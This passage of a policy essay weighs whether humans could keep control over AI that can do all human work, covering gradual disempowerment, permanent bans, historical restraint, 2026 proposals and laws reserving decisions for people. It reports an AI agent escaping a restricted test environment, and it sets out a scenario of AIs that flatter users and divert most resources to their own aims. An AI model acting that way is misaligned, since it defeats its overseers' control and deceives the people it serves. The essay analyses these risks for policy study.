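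Kulveit rejects this picture of how states and companies work. A prime minister or chief executive often serves the institution as much as they direct it, because a leader who ignores its interests loses the job. Kulveit expects institutions to align AI with their own interests, not with those of their leaders. He points out that the British government still does many things in the name of the King, who decides hardly any of them.

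Another commenter on Davidson's post noted that the monarchy is not a clear example of gradual loss. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up power knowing what had happened to other monarchs. That looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrender. But the monarchy does show that a ruler can keep the formal right to approve laws for centuries after losing real control over them.

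Kulveit's objection also leaves governments with a difficult choice. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, the president could rule without the civil servants, judges and soldiers who can now refuse an order. A constitution might require AI to obey several people or bodies that check each other, but each would still need to understand what the AI was doing. Davidson asks why officials would not notice that they were losing power and change the AI's goals.

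Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raises a similar objection. If each person could have an AI adviser that was aligned with them, shareholders and politicians could ask whether a proposed change would eventually leave them powerless, and reject it if so. Greenblatt thinks their desire to keep their own power would be enough for at least some people to remain in control, even if they disagreed with each other or didn't care about humanity. He doesn't claim to have proved this, and he worries that some people would use AI to seize power from others.

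Defenders of *Gradual Disempowerment* answer with a thought experiment in which two groups of people each have an AI system. One group tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The other gives the same instruction but adds that people must remain in charge. If only the more powerful group survives, the first group is likely to win, and its members may no longer be in charge. Greenblatt asks why only one group should survive. If both can, the cautious group may fall behind but keep control of what it has. The disagreement is largely about how ruthless competition would be and how much performance people would have to give up to stay in charge.

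Good advice may not help much if people don't want to hear it. Political leaders already appoint bad advisers when better ones are available. An AI that follows its user's wishes might not question a cherished belief if the user didn't want it to, even if the belief led to disaster. If an official asked how to keep the state under human control, an AI aligned with the state might refuse to help with anything that looked like undermining the state.

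Greenblatt's objection applies more strongly to people who already control a company or government than to everyone else. An ordinary citizen might have an AI adviser too, but Kulveit notes that a large company could afford a much more capable one. In a lawsuit today, the citizen's lawyer may still outwit the company's lawyers, because both sides rely on human minds. A cheap AI system would have less chance against one with thousands of times as much computing power. Public funding could narrow the gap, for instance by giving every citizen an equally capable representative, but citizens would then depend on the state to keep paying for it.

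Greenblatt also says that an aligned AI that made all of a person's decisions would be even better than one that only gave advice. Such an AI might serve the person's interests very well, but the person would not have effective control if they had stopped forming their own view of those interests. His objection counts against step 3 only if at least some people keep forming their own view of their interests.

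Although Davidson is sceptical, he tried to construct the best case for the view he doubts. His scenario has about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. Their AI systems don't seek power, but they are not fully aligned with their users and spend some resources on aims that people would consider worthless. Users prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, so companies stop offering blunt advice. People who refuse to take part fall behind, and those who join in adopt beliefs that justify it. In the end, anyone who wants to compete must use AI that gives them a little of what they want and keeps more than 99% for its own aims.

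Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. He doubts that AI would stay partly aligned for long, because millions of AIs could work on alignment and would either solve it or turn out to be seriously misaligned themselves. A defender of the paper replied that solving alignment might not be enough, because competition could stop people from using the safer AI if it were slower or less capable.

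The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that humanity was ever in charge. Mowshowitz quotes his observation that a single person already has almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet society rarely unites to exploit anyone except criminals. Cowen expects competing AI systems to check each other in the same way. If this worked, it would protect everyone, including people who own nothing.

Mowshowitz replies that human preferences have largely shaped the world, even without anyone in charge, because people made the decisions and others needed their cooperation. Cowen assumes that people will own all AI and therefore control it, but Mowshowitz expects many owners to let their AI act on its own because it performs better that way. If they do, rivalry among AI systems might protect people no better than rivalry among people protects monkeys, even if the systems don't conspire against anyone.

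### Would people resist?

People who are losing their influence may fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios describe how losses of influence reinforce each other but neglect how societies correct themselves. These scenarios treat people as onlookers, even though people form movements, go on strike and start revolutions. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in different places. For example, the European Union's stronger social protection might soften job losses, while the Chinese government might use its control over the economy to restrict how companies deploy AI.

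Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811–1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded limits on the use of AI. Jedlička argues that today's threatened workers may be better placed to organise because many are highly skilled.

Jedlička acknowledges that the machine breakers often had only a short-lived effect and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Some people may also side with AI because they work for companies that depend on it or because they have grown attached to it. He expects conflict between these "AI-loyalists" and people who have lost their jobs or independence. Either side could win, so his criticism gives more reason to doubt that human influence would decline smoothly than to expect people to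 keep control.

The criticism also misses part of the original argument. Kulveit and colleagues allow that people might object, but expect an AI-enhanced security apparatus to make a revolution much harder, and economic and political losses to weaken people's ability to organise. Mowshowitz likewise expects the ability to rebel to fade, and considers it one of the main checks on institutions. Jedlička is right that *Gradual Disempowerment* says little about how such a conflict would unfold, but a movement of people whom institutions no longer need would have fewer ways to win it.

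The timing of people's response therefore matters a great deal. Davidson thinks that a gradual process would give people time to understand the problem and respond, with AI's help. That is an advantage over a sudden takeover, but during those years people could also lose the wages, skills and political influence they would need to respond effectively. Early resistance, if it succeeded, could protect everyone, not just owners of capital, because workers don't need capital to resist. Jedlička argues that people may act on what they expect from AI before the most advanced systems arrive, though he considers the timing uncertain. If they did, they would be resisting while employers still needed their labour and governments still needed their taxes.

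## Could humanity refrain for ever from developing such AI?

None of the technical obstacles to such AI looks permanent, so the first exception probably depends on people choosing not to develop it. They would have to keep to that choice for ever, because a temporary ban would only delay the outcome.

On Hear This Idea, Garfinkel used farming to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose the people of the Near East had foreseen in 10,000 BC that farming would lead to empires and autocratic states, and had somehow kept an agreement not to farm for 5,000 years. Once the agreement broke down, someone might plant a few crops, and the empires and autocratic states would still follow, 5,000 years later. Garfinkel grants that international agreement is easier now than in the Stone Age. But the parties would still have to abstain permanently from something that gives an advantage to whoever adopts it. He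 calls this "a bit of a hard push", though he does not put the chance at zero.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalizes this pessimism in his technological completion conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The idea is plausible because many people with different motives keep searching, and only one of them has to succeed. Dung's premise that someone will build dangerous AI if humanity can is a similar but narrower claim that includes a deadline.

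Whether the conjecture rules out a lasting ban on AI depends on what its condition covers. If the condition refers to development in general, as Bostrom's wording suggests, the conjecture implies that a ban on AI alone would eventually fail, because people would go on improving computers, brain scanners and mathematics. If it refers only to work on the technology in question, the conjecture allows for a successful ban. It is unproven on either reading. People have left many possible technologies unbuilt, but modern science is only a few centuries old, which is too short a time to show that people will never build them.

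### How long a ban could last

Suppose a worldwide ban has a 1% chance of failing each year, meaning that somebody finishes the AI before anyone can stop them. The probability that the ban survives *t* years is 0.99<sup>*t*</sup>, which is 37% for 100 years and less than 1% for 500. A yearly risk of 1% is not especially high. If 100 states and companies could build the AI, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so each year, the combined risk would be about 1%.

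A ban can last for ever only if this risk falls, and falls fast enough. If the yearly chance of breaking starts at a small value *h* and shrinks by a fraction *d* each year, the probability that the ban never breaks is approximately

e^(−*h*/*d*).

If the annual risk of the ban failing starts at 1% and shrinks by 2% each year, the ban has a 61% chance of lasting for ever. That chance drops to about 13% if the risk shrinks by only 0.5% each year, and to about 8% if the risk starts at 5% and shrinks by 2% each year.

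Even a yearly risk that falls towards zero can be too high for restraint to last for ever. Suppose the chance that restraint breaks is 1 in 100 in the first year, 1 in 101 in the second, 1 in 102 in the third, and so on. The probability that it survives *t* years is then 99/(99 + *t*), which also approaches zero.

| Yearly chance that the ban breaks | Survives 100 years | Survives 500 years | Survives for ever |
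|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 1 in 100, then 1 in 101, then 1 in 102 … | 50% | 17% | 0% |
| 1% at first, shrinking by 2% each year | 65% | 61% | 61% |

If the risk of a ban failing shrinks by 2% each year, most of the risk comes early. A ban that survives its first century has about a 94% chance of lasting for ever.

The risk could shrink if a taboo grew stronger with each generation, inspectors got better at their work, or the companies that would profit most from breaking the ban ceased to exist. But technical progress would increase the risk. If the AI cost $10 billion to build when the ban began, and the cost halved every two years, it would cost about $10 million after 20 years and about $10,000 after 40. The ban would at first have to restrain a few states and very large companies, and later almost everybody. To keep the risk falling, governments would probably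 have to stop progress in chips and algorithms too, which comes close to the general halt in Bostrom's condition.

### What it would take to stop

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity could survive the threat from AI:

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, so nobody builds extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
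- Alignment: powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy people.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable AI that does want to destroy them.

They compare these to layers of Swiss cheese, because humanity survives if any one layer stops the danger. But they count a future as survival even if AI governs humanity, so long as people keep considerable freedom in their personal lives. Alignment and oversight could therefore save humanity without preserving its control over the long-run future. Only the two plateaus would make the first exception true.

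Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, so they need a ban that is stable once it exists. The mildest one they discuss would allow roughly today's AI and forbid anything more powerful, but that limit would be hard to define precisely. A stricter one would forbid machine learning altogether, and the strictest would forbid artificial computation, for example by outlawing programming languages. The stricter bans are easier to define, but people would have to give up far more under them. Governments could enforce a ban by treaty, as they do with chemical weapons, or by controlling the specialised chips that large AI models need, which are scarce and very difficult to make.

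For humanity to choose any of these, decision-makers would have to believe that AI is extremely dangerous, judge that the danger outweighs the benefits, and manage to act together. Cappelen and colleagues think all three would be difficult. They cite a 2024 interview with Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as evidence that people disagree about the danger. Amodei said that there was no emergency yet, only "a line on a graph" that "weirdos like me" believed in.

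That obstacle has since become smaller. By September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was calling on developers to slow down so that safety work could keep up. But he also described what people would lose under a ban. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. OpenAI made a similar case in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), saying it expected the technology to lead to a much better world. For a ban to be permanent, every generation would have to resist the temptation of such benefits, including people dying of diseases that AI might cure.

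The more people rely on AI, the harder it will be to stop developing it. Cappelen and colleagues warn of "points of no return", after which AI is so deeply embedded in private life, culture and the economy that people can hardly resist further development. A ban is therefore probably easier to introduce early, when fewer people believe they need one.

Even governments that agreed about the danger might keep going because their rivals did. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, describes four ways such a race could end. Agreement or outside force could stop it, one side could win and stop the others, the racers could destroy each other's ability to continue, or several could reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) at about the same time. If one side won or several finished together,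 such AI would have been developed. A war that destroyed the laboratories and chip factories would stop development only until the survivors rebuilt them. Humanity could therefore refrain for ever only through agreement or outside force, and either would have to last.

Cappelen and colleagues see three ways in which humanity might still arrive at a ban. After a long public debate, governments might conclude that developing such AI is wrong, much as many societies came to reject chattel slavery. Governments might also act out of self-interest, because AI could upset an order that favours them. Such a ban could be quite stable, since the people enforcing it would benefit from it. It would leave humans in control, though perhaps very few of them.

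AI could also persuade humanity to stop, perhaps because AI systems don't want to improve themselves. This would be an odd way to preserve human control, because people would have made one of their most important decisions on a machine's advice.

The third possibility is an accident, which could convince people that AI is dangerous and provide an obvious capability for governments to ban jointly. It would have to be large enough to frighten them, but very large accidents are less likely, and the largest might leave nobody alive to pass a ban. People would also have to blame the AI and believe that its developers couldn't simply fix it, but developers can usually offer a fix or blame a human operator. A near miss might be enough, and so might an accident faked by supporters of a ban.

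Cappelen and colleagues cite the *Hindenburg* disaster, which ended the development of airships, and the nuclear accidents that made reactors harder to build. They also point out that car crashes, which kill more than a million people a year, and air pollution, which kills about seven million, have not led to comparable bans. None of the restraints they cite has lasted a thousand years, and some have not lasted a century. Engineers in California have since flown a large new rigid airship, and two new reactors began operating in the US state of Georgia in 2023 and 2024, more than four decades after the accident at Three Mile Island.

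### When people have held back before

Past cases of restraint differ in how much people gave up by abstaining, how easily others could detect a violation, and how long the restraint lasted.

In 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then banned the cloning of babies, and nobody is known to have cloned one since. People give up little by abstaining, because few want a clone and infertile couples have other options. But research on animals continued, and in 2018 a Chinese team announced that it had cloned monkeys. Later that year the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, showing that one small laboratory could break a closely related taboo.

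The treaty banning biological weapons took effect in 1975, but it has no inspectors, and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine plant. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Most other states seem to have complied. They gave up little, because such weapons are hard to use and the great powers already had nuclear ones.

Nuclear weapons are easier to detect than AI development, since inspectors can look for enrichment plants and seismometers can pick up tests. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built. This restraint is impressive, because a threatened state may be in much more danger without them. But states have limited only the spread and use of nuclear weapons, and a ban on ever developing them would have failed in 1945, when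 the first one was tested.

The best-known example of a society giving up a technology is Japan's retreat from guns, which the writer Noel Perrin described in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Japanese armies used guns widely in the late 16th century. The Tokugawa shoguns, who came to power in 1603, tightly controlled gunmaking, and guns lost most of their military importance for more than two centuries. Historians dispute how far Japan gave them up, because local lords kept arsenals and farmers used guns to scare off animals. The country was also at peace and had little contact with foreign rivals. It rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853.

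| Technology | Cost of abstaining | Detecting a violation | How long restraint has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning babies | Low | Fairly easy after a birth, hard before | About 30 years |
| Biological weapons | Low for most states | Hard | About 50 years, with serious violations |
| Nuclear weapons | High for threatened states | Fairly easy | About 80 years without use in war, but nine states have them |
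| Guns in Japan | Low in peace and isolation | Fairly easy with few gunsmiths | About 250 years, and only in part |
| AI that can do everything people do | Very high | Fairly easy while it needs huge data centres, harder later | No ban yet |

Complete restraint has been easiest where people had little to gain from breaking it. AI that could do all human work would give whoever built it an enormous advantage, so cloning is a poor guide to whether people would abstain. Nuclear weapons are a better guide. They suggest that a few powerful states can slow the spread of something valuable as long as making it takes large, visible facilities. This is a reason to expect that a ban on AI could work for some decades, but a much weaker reason to expect it to last once AI can be built in small facilities.

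However, the historical record may understate how often humanity refrains from developing a technology, because people remember the technologies that somebody eventually built and may never hear of those that everyone left alone. But the ones left alone were probably not worth much to anyone, so they are weak evidence about AI.

### Who wants never, and who wants later

A few proposals from late 2026 do aim to prevent such AI permanently. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

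*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include AI that merely matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would cover the AI in step 1 of the argument. It might even cover AI that people already use, which would be harder to ban than AI they have never had. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president thought it might qualify as artificial general intelligence.

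A bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders would ban artificial superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for some violations (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before that Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A British bill also seeks a ban (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The campaigner Andrea Miotti wants governments to act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot" (Miotti, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026).

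In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre also proposes something closer to a permanent ban than a delay. He wants governments to prevent the development of AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, mainly by capping the computing power developers may use, while allowing AI that remains a tool. The limits would have no end date, though a later government could lift them. When world leaders at the United Nations called for a slower race in September 2026, Aguirre welcomed the calls in *Statement* (2026) but said the situation needed practical solutions.

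Most other proposals would delay such AI rather than forbid it for ever. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre helped to found, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it. A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a treaty led by the United States and China. The parties would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and stop dangerous research until development could go ahead safely. Limits on research address the problem of falling costs better than controls on chips alone, but inspectors would find a new algorithm much harder to detect than a new data centre.

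The AI companies want to slow AI development, not stop it. Amodei promised in a September essay that progress would "still seem fast", and in November he set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to the first essay, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public.

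On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it, but OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

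A company can pause briefly on its own, as OpenAI did in September when it stopped training and testing its strongest models after one of its AI agents broke out of a restricted test environment. Constantin quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI gives this disadvantage as its reason for wanting shared rules, and the disadvantage would be far greater if the pause had no end.

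The proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next a typical probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8. Better models have lower scores. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. He wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, but thinks perplexity has serious drawbacks as a limit. It measures a model before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, so developers could respect the limit and still use that stage to make their models more capable.

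In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose an estimated 52% as fast as at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Developers would take about 19 years to reach a level that they would otherwise reach in 10.

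A proposal to delay such AI could become a permanent ban if the conditions for ending the delay were never met. Scientists might never agree that superintelligence is safe, or people might never learn to monitor it well enough for companies to pass the next limit. The ban would then have to last through decades of pressure from people who had expected it to end. If it failed, the delay would at least have given governments time to choose which decisions to keep away from AI.

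## Could such AI be developed but kept away from large-scale decisions?

People could build AI that can do everything they do and still keep the large-scale decisions for themselves. This exception could take any of three forms:

- No use: somebody builds the AI, but nobody ever puts it to work.
- Work only: AI writes software, designs medicines and builds houses, but plays no part in decisions about laws, budgets or wars.
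- Advice only: AI also advises governments and companies, but people decide.

Never using the AI would be almost as hard as never building it. A company that had spent billions of dollars on it would want the money back, and a thief could run a stolen copy. Governments would need much the same inspectors and penalties as for a ban on development.

If AI were allowed to do work but not give advice, officials would be turning down better advice than any person could give them. Work is also hard to separate from decisions. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warned against automating peer review, in which scientists judge each other's papers. Narayanan thinks that automating this seemingly routine work would give AI control over the direction of research.

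The most realistic option is to let AI advise but not decide, because people could get most of AI's benefits without giving up their positions of authority. But this restriction is also the one people could most easily lose without noticing.

### When advice becomes the decision

Suppose a central bank committee sets interest rates eight times a year, and an AI system recommends a rate before each meeting. Over ten years, the committee adopts 79 of the 80 recommendations. That record doesn't show whether the committee or the AI is deciding, because the members may have worked out the same rates themselves.

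The bank could measure the AI's influence by having members record their own choice, with reasons, before they see the AI's. Suppose they agree with the AI at 60 meetings and disagree at 20, then switch to the AI's rate at 19 of those 20. The AI's advice could change their choice only when they disagreed, and it did so 95% of the time.

Committee members who switch to the AI's view because it points out an error in their figures, one they can check, are still using their own judgement. If they switch because the AI is usually right, they have delegated the decision. A rule against delegation would therefore have to require members to have a reason for each switch other than the AI's track record, and to be able to defend it without the AI's help. Such a rule would sometimes make decisions worse, because an AI that is usually right is often right for reasons its users can't follow.

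Without such a rule, people can gradually move from taking an AI's advice to delegating decisions to it, while still calling the arrangement advice. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* interprets an interview with Narayanan as describing a not-too-distant future in which chief executives can defer to AI on most or all big company decisions. If that reading is right, even a prominent defender of human control expects something close to delegation.

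### The case for slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case that people can stay in charge. Their category of "normal" technology includes major ones such as electricity. They expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, with people and organisations in control.

They distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion, which discussions of AI often conflate. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only invention, the development of new methods such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products and applications. Diffusion is the spread of their use through society, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work.

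Electricity is the main historical example. Factory owners gained little when they first electrified. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes do serious harm. They had earlier compiled about 50 cases of machine learning being used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason for caution is that complex systems fail in ways that tests miss. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly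 detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

Learning by trial and error is also slow when errors hurt people. A chess program can play itself millions of times in a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Learning to make economic policy may require experiments on whole populations, and societies are unlikely to allow many of those.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI as it takes over more tasks, much as factory work shifted from manual labour to supervising machines. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and limits on what each system can access to having a person approve every action. They think such approval would either become a formality or lose out to less careful competitors. They also expect people to spend more time specifying exactly what they want.

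They expect market forces to help, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But that pressure depended on crashes being visible and regulators being able to punish the companies responsible. A bad investment strategy or foreign policy may take years to show its effects, so the market would be a weaker check on AI that makes such decisions.

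### Replies from those who expect faster change

The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027*. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, objects that they look at the most cautious users, when the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals took years to buy and install sepsis tools, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals deciding to adopt it. It also cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week.

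It also mentions April 2025 press reports that AI might have suggested the formula behind President Trump's tariffs, which the government denied. Whether or not that happened, it easily could have. An official can bring AI into a large-scale decision through a single conversation with a chatbot, without first making physical changes such as rebuilding a factory.

The AI Futures Project adds that fast adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces would matter much more than slow adoption elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their case can't show that people would keep AI away from decisions about war.

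Kokotajlo's group also does not accept that AI must learn slowly. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed may only show that those systems learned inefficiently. The group thinks that monitoring and access limits will work while AI is close to human ability, but doubts that they would restrain far more capable AI with hostile aims.

Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies, because a gradual change can still lead to something new.

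In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, the two camps agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that if people developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the results would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that unlikely and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030.

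### What 2026 has added

The evidence since then supports each side on different points, but both underestimated how soon AI would make new discoveries. According to the joint essay, AI would be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By late 2026, AI had solved major open problems in mathematics.

The evidence on forecasting is less clear. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict. In the Metaculus contests described earlier, the best bots went from far behind a team of professionals to a statistical tie in about a year. A tie is compatible with the prediction, and if people are near the limit, AI should level off there. If AI instead pulls clearly ahead over the next year or two, the prediction will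 have been wrong, and there will be one less reason to think that people could keep up with AI as decision-makers.

The spread of AI looks more like what Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Narayanan said in his talk that the last stage, in which organisations rebuild themselves around AI, had hardly begun even in software engineering. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes giving the same result each time, coping with small changes, knowing when an answer is wrong, and failing in ways people can repair. An agent that always succeeds at the same 70% of its tasks is useful because people can give it only those tasks, but one that fails unpredictably 30% of the time on any task is not. Narayanan thinks an AI agent can be general-purpose, automated or trusted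 with high stakes, but for now only two of these at once.

This is good evidence that institutions will not hand large-scale decisions to AI in the next few years. It is much weaker evidence for the exception, which has to last forever, because unreliability is a technical fault that developers are trying to fix. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves don't claim that progress will stop at the world they describe, and they say they don't know what comes after it.

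A refusal to let AI make large-scale decisions could last if it rests on principle. Both camps agree that current AI should not have autonomous control over nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions, but a footnote to the Asterisk essay shows that they differ about the future. The *AI 2027* camp thinks it may make sense to hand important decisions to AI once people have rigorously shown it to be aligned or adequately controlled. Narayanan regards a future in which AI owns and runs companies as dystopian even if the AI is aligned, because of what it would do to human dignity and democracy. Only an objection like his gives people a reason to keep refusing after AI becomes reliable. He presents continued refusal as a political fight that people would have to win, and allows that it may become impossible in some distant future.

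### Slow people and good tools

Tyler Cowen agrees that people will slow things down. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), he expects that humanity will have to rebuild all its institutions around AI, and notes that the United States took 40 years to distribute electricity well. He thinks strong AI will take less time than that, but far more than a year or two.

However, Cowen doubts that anyone can keep a more productive technology out of the market in the medium to long term. Protectionism may delay it, but people can buy AI's work from abroad. Human bottlenecks are therefore a reason to expect a long transition, but little reason to expect that AI will be kept out of large-scale decisions permanently. Cowen's argument is about markets, though, and a parliament doesn't have to choose the least expensive way to make laws.

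Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that AI acting alone should be compared with people who use AI as a tool. If people always have tools as capable as the autonomous systems, the gap between the two may stay small, so people might lose little by keeping control and face little pressure to hand it over.

Autonomous AI would keep some advantages over tools that people use. An equally good tool may not exist for every task, and an AI that knows the final goal can take it into account at every step. It also doesn't lose time passing information to and from a person, but this matters mainly for short, frequent tasks. For example, mental arithmetic helps a shopper save a little money, but someone making a large financial decision can use a calculator.

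Large-scale decisions are often slow already, so the delay from involving a person may matter least there, except in crises and wars. Suppose a person needs two days to study an AI's analysis and decide. That would be too slow for share trading, where prices move in less than a second, but it would add only about 1% to the time needed for a national budget that takes six months to prepare.

Grace also argues that people have reason to prefer a slightly worse human team to an AI whose values they can't verify. This reason would weaken if researchers learned to verify an AI's values.

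The experiments described earlier are a reason not to rely too much on tools, since people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Grace's argument still holds if the loss in performance is small enough for institutions to accept. But it also requires the person using the tool to do some of the judging, which raises the problem of the central bank committee again.

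### Rules that reserve decisions for people

Several laws and political commitments already reserve some decisions for people, or at least require that people can intervene.

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves open | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee, override and stop high-risk AI | AI may still make the decision | Not yet binding on most high-risk systems |
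| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | No serious decision about a person based solely on automated processing | Exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws | In force since 2018 |
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons | People keep control over the decision to use them | Warnings, targeting and advice | Political commitment without inspections |
| Italy's Law 132 of 2025, Article 15 | Judges decide on law, facts, evidence and rulings | AI may help with research and drafting | In force since October 2025 |
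| Arizona's health insurance law | A doctor must review each denial of care as medically unnecessary | Insurers may automate approvals | In force since July 2026 |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, avoid over-relying on them, disregard their output and stop them, but it generally doesn't require a person to make or approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, where two qualified people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

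The high-risk list covers areas such as hiring, credit, policing, migration and courts. It omits most large-scale decisions, including those about interest rates, national budgets and corporate investment. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The EU has also postponed the duty. A new regulation gave the listed high-risk systems another 16 months, until 2 December 2027, without changing what the law requires on human oversight (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The Act will take full effect only in 2028 (European Parliament, 2025, *AI Act*). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo considers the changes mostly cosmetic and says the EU has only gained time. The delay shows how competitive pressure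 can weaken even a modest rule before it applies.

Article 22 of the GDPR comes closer to a ban on delegation. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary or the person explicitly consents, but it must let the person contest the result and ask for human intervention. Other laws can also authorise such decisions if they include suitable safeguards.

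The EU's highest court has partly closed the gap left by the word "solely", which seems to exempt automated decisions that a human merely rubber-stamps. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks, the court held that producing the score can itself count as the automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. As with the central bank committee, advice that settles the outcome is a decision, no matter who signs the letter. But Article 22 protects individuals from decisions about themselves, not from decisions that affect everyone, so nobody could use it to stop a government from letting AI write a budget or a declaration of war.

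Some changes loosen the rules. The United Kingdom's version, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, allows most automated decisions as long as people can challenge them, but keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed clarifying that companies may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could make it.

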